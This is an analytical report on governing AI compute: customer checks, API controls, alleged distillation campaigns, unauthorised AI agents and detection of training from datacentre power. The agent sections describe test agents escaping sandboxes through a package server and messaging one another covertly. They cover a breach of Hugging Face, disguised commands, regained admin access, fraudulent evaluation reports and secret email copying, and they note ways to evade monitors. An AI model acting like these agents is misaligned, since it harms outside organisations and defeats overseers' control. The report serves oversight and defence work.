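The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that broad customer checks for AI would collect a great deal of private information and catch few criminals. Much of its case concerns AI developers that check who uses their models, but the objections also apply to compute providers. Records of what customers do could reveal a company's product plans or its clients' security weaknesses, and a single theft would expose information about thousands of companies. Researchers and journalists might avoid legitimate work if they knew the government could review it. Compliance would cost small companies proportionately more. *Comprehensive AI governance* adds that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, has judged know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers incompatible with other rules, including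 those on privacy.

Cato's evidence on effectiveness comes from American banks, which must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Cato says that in a single year the system cost $59 billion and generated 28 million reports on customers, but led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority, or roughly one for every 100,000 reports. The figure leaves out other agencies' investigations and any crimes that the system deterred, so it understates the benefits. Even so, a ratio that low makes copying the system hard to justify. Cato also expects that honest customers will answer questions truthfully, while criminals will lie or spread their work across accounts and open-weight models.

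The best reply is that far fewer customers rent large-scale compute than use cash. At the same assumed price, a customer that exceeded the November rule's limit for a full year would pay about $17 million, and the provider would already know its name, bank and chip-hours. Checking who owns such a customer adds little to what a careful business would do before signing the contract. A customer could still lie, but it would need a false identity that passes a credit check, and it would have to make large payments under that identity for months. Cato itself accepts customer checks when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems, and the same reasoning supports checks on a small group of very large renters.

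That reply fails for small jobs. If regulators lowered the limit enough to cover the tax firm's 64 chips, they would be questioning ordinary businesses about purchases of around $100. Cato's comparison with bank reporting would then be fair, and might even understate the intrusion. Identifying agents could reduce privacy further, because an agent's instructions may reveal more about a business than its invoices do. Providers can avoid some of this loss of privacy by leaving the instructions with the customer and recording only who authorised the agent, how many chips it may rent and when the permission ends.

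## Controls on access to models through an API

A company training an AI model can get a lot of help from another developer's model. The company sends requests through an API, and the developer hosting the model can read, limit or refuse them. How much the developer learns about the company's training depends on what the company uses the model for.

### Three ways to use a hosted model

A hosted model can do the research for a training run that takes place elsewhere. The tax firm's agent might run on a closed model, which customers can reach only through an API, while the training runs on 64 rented chips. The host receives the agent's code, its error messages and any results the agent sends back for analysis, but doesn't see the chips or the finished weights.

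The agent can also use the closed model's outputs as training data, which is called distillation. It could ask the closed model ten thousand tax questions and fine-tune its open-weight model on the answers. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, notes that most leading providers of closed models explicitly ban this. An agent told only to improve the firm's answers might therefore break the contract without anyone at the firm deciding to.

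Finally, the host can do the training itself. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, the host trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer uses the result through the same API.

| Use | What the host sees | Main controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model does the research | Requests, answers, any results sent back | Identity checks, access tiers, regional bans, usage monitoring | The training run |
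| Outputs become training data | Volume, repetition, links between accounts | Rate limits, usage monitoring, hiding the model's reasoning | What the customer does with the answers |
| Host fine-tunes the model | Every training example, the size of the run, the new model | Review of the data, tests of the result | The customer's purpose |

Hosted fine-tuning gives the host the most control. The host needs that control because fine-tuning can disable a model's safety guardrails, a finding by Qi and colleagues that *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites. A review of the data should catch openly dangerous examples but could miss a harmful set whose examples each look harmless, so the host should also test the new model before giving the customer access. Filters outside the model, rate limits and the power to close the account still work after fine-tuning, because the customer never holds the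 weights.

### The hosts' current rules

Ansari compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of 22 May 2026. All four tie requests to an account, but Ansari distinguishes this from full know-your-customer checks. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances, so most customers may never have to provide either. Identity checks also don't prevent someone from using a stolen login.

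Access tiers depend mainly on how much a customer spends. OpenAI has a free tier and five paid ones, which customers reach by spending between $5 and $1,000. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute and its fourth allows 4,000. These limits exist largely to manage billing and capacity, although a host could lower them for a customer it distrusts. Google also asks customers to consent explicitly to extra terms before they use certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable.

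Regional bans are stricter, at least as written. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries.

Usage monitoring depends on how long the host keeps its records. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but approved customers can have their content left out. Google keeps such records for 90 days, or 60 for some advanced models. If a host with 30-day logs discovered a misuse campaign only after three months, it would have lost the content of the first two months unless it had flagged that traffic earlier.

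### What the companies allege about distillation

Most of the public evidence on distillation comes from Anthropic. It accused three Chinese developers of it in February 2026 and published larger figures in September, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | What connected them, according to Anthropic |
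|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February disclosure) | Over 150,000 | Not given separately | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, metadata leading to named researchers |
| Moonshot AI (February disclosure) | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Metadata matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax (February disclosure) | Over 13 million | Not given separately | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |
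| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | One fixed prompt used to extract Claude's reasoning |
| DeepSeek (14 days in July 2026) | Over 12 million | Not reported | Not reported |

The three February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic had also written to US senators in June about Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that this complaint covered 28.8 million exchanges from April to June. The September figures cover some of the same months, so the two totals should not be added together. The June complaint has far more accounts and far fewer exchanges than the September figures, which suggests that Anthropic counted different things.

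According to the February disclosure, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which made Claude the grader for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic responded by building classifiers to detect distillation and tools to find coordinated accounts. It tightened verification for the education, security research and start-up programmes that fraudsters had exploited most, and shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) said the company had disrupted every operation described in the report. If Anthropic's attribution is right, DeepSeek still came back, with about eighty times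 as many exchanges in two weeks of July as in the whole February case.

OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a House committee dated 12 February. It said Chinese companies were getting around its access restrictions through third-party routers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times about the June complaint. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. In Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims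 against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The article also mentions that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had trained Claude on their books without permission.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, because its February post gives totals and descriptions without the underlying logs. The company also has a motive to make the accusation, since it has long supported export controls and presents distillation as an argument for them. Anthropic's own conduct is a weaker objection. It is a fair reason to doubt the company's moral standing, but it doesn't show whether the fake accounts existed. The ministry's defence of distillation as a technique doesn't answer that charge either.

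American agencies have backed the accusations, but somewhat carelessly. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data taken between late 2024 and mid-2025 from American models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download without a fake account.

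Several Chinese companies probably used Claude heavily in breach of its terms. The U.S. agencies' further claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector relies on distillation.

Compute rules would mostly miss this kind of training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on all of them would take 9 × 10²² FLOP, or about six weeks on 64 H100s. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale needs advanced chips, which is true of pre-training the student model and of large reinforcement learning runs, but not of a fine-tuning run this size. Export controls don't cover the API traffic itself,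 according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), so for now the hosts mostly have to enforce their own contracts.

### How hosts detect distillation

A single distillation request can look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

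Rate limits on each account help less than they seem to. Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, spread evenly over 3,500 accounts, averages about 860 per account, while Anthropic's lowest tier allows each account 72,000 requests a day. The limit would still force a campaign that size to use at least 42 lowest-tier accounts or pay for a higher tier, and either choice leaves payment records and links that investigators can follow.

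The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more usage than an individual would need. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since a campaign spread over several hosts may look small to each one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun working together on this, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Global Times.

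Pattern detection is weaker when the requests come from real people. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude. Such questions would be as varied as ordinary traffic, so a host would have to rely on links between the accounts sending them.

Hosts can also make the answers less useful for training. Ansari found that OpenAI returns only summaries of its models' reasoning and that Google's API returns a signed marker in place of the reasoning, whereas Anthropic would return the full text to customers who asked for it. Withholding reasoning is only a partial defence, since DeepSeek had asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. The agencies also suggest subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. That could work, but a customer flagged by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing it.

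Such mistakes will probably become more common with AI agents, since an agent testing a tax assistant might have good reason to send the same instruction ten thousand times a night.

### Ordinary research and dangerous research

Detecting research help is harder than detecting distillation, because people who build harmless models ask the same questions as people who build dangerous ones. Both need to fix a training script, write a grader or find out why a run became unstable. They differ in the size of the run, the data and the purpose, but the API provider doesn't see these.

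The Cato Institute makes a similar point about hacking. It notes that if a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang entered the same prompt to map a network, nobody could tell them apart without knowing more about the users. The same is true of the known cases of AI research. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to study reinforcement learning and model design, and the agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent for its own software development. This work was objectionable because of who was doing it, since thousands of permitted customers presumably send similar requests.

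False flags are a bigger problem when dangerous accounts are rare. Suppose that 100,000 accounts do machine-learning work and ten of them are helping to build a dangerous successor model. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag nine dangerous accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. If the host automatically suspended every flagged account, it would cut off about 111 legitimate customers for each dangerous one.

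Human review of these flags is feasible. At two hours per account, it would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A classifier applied to individual requests would be far less practical because, with the same error rate and a thousand requests from each account, it would raise about a million false alarms.

The same classifier would do much better against distillation. If 3,500 of the 100,000 accounts belonged to a campaign like Alibaba's, it would flag 3,150 of them and 965 innocent ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be correct. The provider could then use one confirmed account to find the rest of the campaign.

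The 90% figure is optimistic for research help, because a host has few confirmed cases to test a classifier on. A sensible host would use the classifier's flags to decide which customers to question. It could ask a customer that makes heavy use of the model for machine learning where it trains its own models and how large the runs are, then compare the answer with what the compute provider knows. The customer could lie, but it would have to give both companies the same false account to avoid a mismatch.

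### Metering, logging and attestation

Ansari's paper rates twenty ways to govern inference by how close they are to being used. Three functions matter most here. Metering measures how much a customer uses, logging records who sent what, and attestation provides evidence that the records are accurate.

| Function | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Tokens per request, including hidden reasoning | Deployable now |
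| Metering | Energy per request | Speculative |
| Logging | Requests traced to an account | Deployable now |
| Logging | Type of task, inferred from which parts of the model were active | About 2 to 3 years |
| Attestation | Host's signature on tool calls and reasoning | Deployable now |
| Attestation | Running the model in a sealed hardware enclave that reports what code it runs | About 2 to 3 years |
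| Attestation | Hardware certificate or mathematical proof for each answer | About 5 to 10 years |

Hosts can already meter usage because they bill by the token. Metering would also let a host apply the kind of inference threshold that Kwon and Casper suggest. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, a customer who generates a trillion tokens with a 100-billion-weight model has used 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The host knows the token count and the model's size, but only for its own service.

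Attestation is the least ready of these controls, and it is the one an outside regulator would need most. Current signatures let a host confirm that nobody has altered its model's reasoning or tool calls between requests, but outsiders can't use them to verify which model ran or whether the host kept complete records. Mathematical proofs could verify both, but for the largest models they require far too much computation to be practical.

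"Deployable" means only that at least one large host already sells the underlying technology, which is little evidence of how well it would work against someone trying to defeat it. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, three against a state-level user, and none against a state-level company that runs the model itself. These ratings are mostly one person's judgements. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and rated the existing signatures more cautiously.

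Metering and logging could therefore support enforcement now for customers' use of models, provided the regulator is willing to trust the host. They would help much less with a developer's use of its own models, because the host is then the company under inspection.

### The open-weight alternative

A customer who loses access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

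Epoch measured the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index, found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

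Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and leading developers withhold some of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. It also cautions that outside hosts may run the open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

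Most other measurements put the lag at four to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from an earlier 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave 6 to 7 months for the same skill. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the lowest recent figure, matching GLM-5.2 to a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

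An API restriction can delay a customer by about four to eight months if the customer is willing to wait for an equivalent open-weight model. Slow enforcement shortens that delay. If open-weight models lag by four months and a host takes two months to find and remove the customer, the restriction causes at most two months of delay.

The delay could be longer if restrictions also stopped distillation. Several of the companies accused of distilling Claude publish the leading open-weight models, so the current lag may be short partly because earlier restrictions failed. Nobody has measured how far these models would fall behind if they couldn't be trained on the outputs of American models.

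A lag of a few months can matter a lot for AI-run training. AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. That month, by Anthropic's index, Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development, and by August it led 26%. If open-weight models lag as far behind in research as in hacking, a customer limited to them would reach the August level between December 2026 and April 2027. This estimate is rough because Anthropic also had better internal models and tools than it sold.

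After that, the host's controls no longer affect the customer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* says that open-weight models have weak safeguards because nobody controls access to them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that the White House's voluntary review of closed models for hacking risk reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones. Open-weight models can also be used for defense, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July break-in.

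Switching requires chips to run the model on, but not many. A thousand agents, each producing 50 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion active weights, would need about 25 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Even at 4% of peak speed, they would need about 250, well below the 758 that exceed the November rule's limit for Chinese customers.

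## AI agents that act without authorisation

Customer checks and API rules depend on an account holder who can answer questions or lose the account. An agent that trains a model without permission either has no account holder behind it or has one who doesn't know what it is doing. It would have to find for itself everything the training run needs.

### What an unauthorised run would need

An agent that tries to fine-tune a copy of itself needs machines, a way to pay or log in, the model's weights, some training data, and enough time to finish without being interrupted.

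| Need | Control on rented machines | On its developer's own cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Customer checks, limits on new accounts | Already there |
| Payment or credentials | Spending caps, credentials that expire | No payment, and often a working login |
| Weights and data | Restricted access to weights, limits on outgoing traffic | Nothing has to leave the building |
| Time | Maximum job lengths, billing alerts | Still needed, but a small run is short |
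| Freedom from interruption | Provider's power to suspend the account | Still needed, and only the developer can interrupt |

On the developer's cluster, the agent mainly needs permission to start a job, and an agent that runs experiments already has it. The forty-minute fine-tuning run described earlier uses about 43 chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 H100s supplies 480,000 chip-hours a day, so even if the company could account for 99% of them, more than a hundred such runs a day could go unnoticed in the other 1%. A quota for each agent would catch these runs sooner than a check of the cluster's total usage.

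The most useful restriction developers can place on an agent is to deny it access to its own weights. An agent normally sends requests to a model running on other machines, so it doesn't need to read the weights to do its work. It could still fine-tune an open-weight model, but the result would not be a copy of itself.

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tested several of these needs separately. Its 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining money, renting machines and copying weights, measure an agent's ability to self-replicate, which means copying itself to new machines and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in nine when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they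 struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running for long. In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

These were controlled tests of separate steps, often against simple defences. A 7% success rate per attempt gives about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts, though a real provider might close the account after the third failure. But the results predate the models of 2026, which are much better at hacking. Self-replication copies a model's weights without changing them, so it is not training.

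### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, not to change any model's weights, so this was not a case of self-training.

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared package server. Many of their tasks were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

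METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used the package server as a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

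| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server, and an OpenAI team notices at around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage find that agents have taken over the package server, and rebuild it |
| 8 July | Agents get back online, a day after testing resumes |
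| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July | An alert points to agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins containment |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the research model |

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It cut the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, and Scientific American reports that the company credited its own AI with an important part in detecting the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection only after the alert on 19 July, eleven days after its agents had got back online. That is enough time for almost 400 consecutive forty-minute fine-tuning runs.

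Containment began within hours of that alert but took until 29 July to complete. OpenAI reported that the research model's family was shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training and inference of the model itself on 25 July and found the remaining version four days later.

The account of detection and containment comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover either. METR's three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often unreliable". The basic story is still well supported, because Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failures.

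### What the incident shows about accounts and monitoring

Many agents shared one login for the package server, so it could not show which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the login from new work after the July outage, but the agents soon found another way to leave messages. METR notes that the new method required only the minimal permissions needed to install software, because the server wasn't designed to keep its users apart. Giving agents separate accounts therefore doesn't isolate them if those accounts give access to a service where they can see what the others have left.

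The monitoring worked better than the response to its warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The company also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this claim already knowing what to look for, and staff would still have had to act on the alert.

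Agents also tried to disguise their work. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors rely on records other than the transcripts METR read. If so, an inspector should ask for those other records.

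The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board was in use. OpenAI found that its ordinary training had sometimes rewarded cheating and improvised communication between agents, which made both more likely later. An agent's unauthorised behaviour could therefore influence the next version of the model without any agent launching a training run, and a control that checks only for unauthorised runs would miss this.

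On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, says they took control of "a large part of OpenAI". His claim goes further than OpenAI's own account. The cluster supported the sandboxes where agents work, and controlling it is not the same as controlling the chips that train models, but the access was the closest the agents came to being able to start jobs of their own.

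### Incidents since October

Many of the incidents companies disclosed in the autumn had happened months earlier. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports, citing Fortune, that OpenAI published four cases from June and had discovered three of them only in August or September. In one case, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it without the owner's consent to buy something its task required. This small example shows that an agent can sometimes pay for what it needs without its developer's money.

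When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the company's public list had 19 incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI privately admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The courts have not tested this allegation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

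Newer incidents followed a similar pattern:

- On 6 October, an OpenAI model assigned to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results, according to Financiarul.
- On 20 October, about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's live website for confidential data. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, relaying a BleepingComputer report, says the testing company Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task and told them never to stop. Trajectory Labs identified them as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm.
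- On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them, Hindustan Times reports.
- In late November, the security company NewCore said two of xAI's agents had made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on its staff accounts, though one owner had told an agent four times not to act on its own. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* adds that the attempts exposed no employee data.

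Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents have already broken out of their developers' systems and into other people's, but that full escape and infiltration by an AI insider remain hypothetical. None of those agents trained a model. An agent would not need to break in elsewhere or fully escape to run unauthorised training on its developer's own cluster.

### Credentials, caps and isolation

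An industry review of the summer's incidents concluded that prompt instructions cannot reliably contain agents. It recommended stronger network isolation, narrower credentials and monitoring of agents' actions, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours. They would have helped in July, when agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and obtained one-year access tokens for OpenAI's package server. But expiry achieves little if an agent can issue new credentials. On 19 July, agents recovered material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. After a breach, a company therefore has to replace both its credentials and the keys that sign them. Expiry also may not stop a job that has already started, so the job scheduler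 should recheck permission during the run.

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. An agent that evaluates models does not need to launch training runs or read weights, so a company can deny it both with little disruption. The principle protects less well against agents whose task is to run experiments, because an unauthorised run uses the same permissions as an authorised one. For those agents, a company would have to rely on quotas and on a record of what each run was for.

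Spending caps work best on rented machines. They restrict an agent that uses its owner's account, but not one that finds someone else's wallet or login. Developers aren't billed for using their own cluster, so they need a compute quota there instead.

Network isolation failed in July because the agents could reach the package server, and the server could reach the internet. OpenAI has since removed that server from the environment. It now runs high-risk code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a single flaw shouldn't let an agent out. The October incident suggests that such layers are necessary. After researchers moved the test to a local copy of Epoch AI's site, some agents found the real server and tried other routes when the researchers blocked direct access. Isolation from the internet doesn't prevent training inside the cluster, so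 a company also has to separate the sandboxes from the machines that train models.

Limits on outgoing traffic are particularly useful for protecting model weights because the files are large. Sending a terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and more than nine days at 10. These limits don't protect passwords, which are small enough to send almost instantly at either speed.

A compute provider can suspend an account faster than any court could act, but it has to know which account to suspend. In July, agents also worked from inside a legitimate customer's application on the cloud service Modal. Suspending that customer would have cut the agents off there but harmed an innocent business, and OpenAI could not have requested it because it didn't yet know its agents were responsible. A developer has the same power over agents on its own cluster, but California alleges that OpenAI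 was slow to use it. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says the company detected an agent's escape from a training run on 20 September within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until people intervened.

### Early detection and copied weights

There are good reasons to expect early detection. The July agents caused an outage, set off alerts and left about 17,600 actions in the records that Hugging Face recovered. They also wrote openly about their deceptions in their reasoning, which monitors can read. An agent that rents chips leaves payment records, and the owner of a cluster has a strong incentive to look for stolen computing time.

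However, the known cases may make detection look easier than it is, because conspicuous agents are the ones people catch. Even in those cases, the delays are long. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that, by late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organisations that its models might have affected them. A short fine-tuning run on idle chips would have no victim to raise the alarm.

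Late detection is much more serious once weights have been copied, because closing the original account doesn't affect copies on other people's machines, and no inspection can prove that every copy is gone. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI took ten days to find the last known running version of one model family on machines it owned and could search freely, and finding copies on other people's machines would be harder. In September, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. No single provider could suspend such a network. The forecast is speculative, and officials found no evidence that AI caused the technology outages that revived interest in it in November.

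A copy still needs chips to run. At the price assumed earlier, one server with eight H100s costs about $14,400 a month, which somebody has to pay, knowingly or not. Training needs more chips than running the copy, and hijacked office computers are poor substitutes. An escaped model could therefore be detected for as long as it operated, even if nobody could ever confirm that it was gone.

Developers are likely to detect an agent early if it attacks other companies or opens new cloud accounts, but unlikely to if it makes a short training run on their own chips. Shutdown also becomes unreliable once the weights have left the developer's systems. Developers should therefore restrict access to weights and limit outgoing traffic before they invest in faster alarms, because those restrictions work even when nobody has noticed anything wrong.

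## Detecting training inside a data centre

A forty-minute fine-tuning run on idle chips harms no one who would report it, but training uses electricity in a recognisable pattern. Researchers are trying to detect training from such physical traces, without relying on records kept by the people or agents who run the machines.

### Why training and inference leave different traces

The chips in a large training run work in step, using a lot of power while they process a batch of data and less while they exchange updates. Each cycle lasts about a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls fairly regularly. The power draw of a building that serves users may vary just as much, but irregularly, because its software adds and removes requests at every step.

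Network traffic also differs between training and inference. If each of the 120 billion parameters in the earlier example needs a two-byte update, one full set of updates is 240 gigabytes, and the chips exchange a new set every cycle. An answer to a user is only a few kilobytes of text. Inside the chip, training changes the weights at the end of each cycle, which inference never does.

Workload classification uses such signals to infer whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported 95% accuracy at identifying AI training in cooperative cloud environments, but noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against operators trying to fool them. Several researchers have since run such tests.

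### Following the rhythm from the power cable

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a building's power supply can reveal a large training run. The run's power draw rises and falls about once a second, so the meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. Averaging over a full second would cancel out the rise and fall, and in the simulations it cut the detection rate to 32%.

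The rhythm also drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link gets congested. In simulations, a test that looks for one fixed rhythm caught 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The solution is the Viterbi algorithm, a tracking method long used in sonar. The tracker divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the path, one frequency per frame, along which the variation is strongest, with a penalty each time the path changes frequency. Training produces a strong frequency that shifts gradually, so a path can follow it, while the strong frequencies in inference are too scattered for a gradual path to connect. If the best path scores above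 a threshold, the tracker raises an alarm.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute periods without a large training run would cause a false alarm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs, which was within four percentage points of the estimated best result any test could achieve on the same data.

These readings all came from a simulation. One large job took 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The model of training is based on published measurements, including a power drop of about 30% while the chips exchange updates. The researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real data. This is the more serious weakness, because the false-alarm rate depends on how inference behaves in a real data centre.

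### What hiding a run costs

The researchers also tested eight ways for an operator to disguise training, and only one often defeated the tracker. The strongest form of that method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. But large training runs last for days or months, so an inspector can combine results from many periods.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at every site, too many for the inspector to act on. The combined test instead keeps a running total, which starts at 1 and is multiplied after each period by 1/(2√p), where p is roughly the share of training-free periods that score at least as high. A period with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and the most ordinary possible period, with p = 1, halves it. The test raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000.

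Against the strongest strategy, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and at least 87% within a day, with a designed false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. For nearly all the runs that escaped, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would probably never flag them, however long it ran.

If the test is left running, a long period with no training also pushes the total close to zero, which would delay an alarm if training began later. Inspectors would therefore have to restart the test regularly, and each restart brings another 0.1% chance of a false alarm. With daily restarts, a site could expect a false alarm about every three years.

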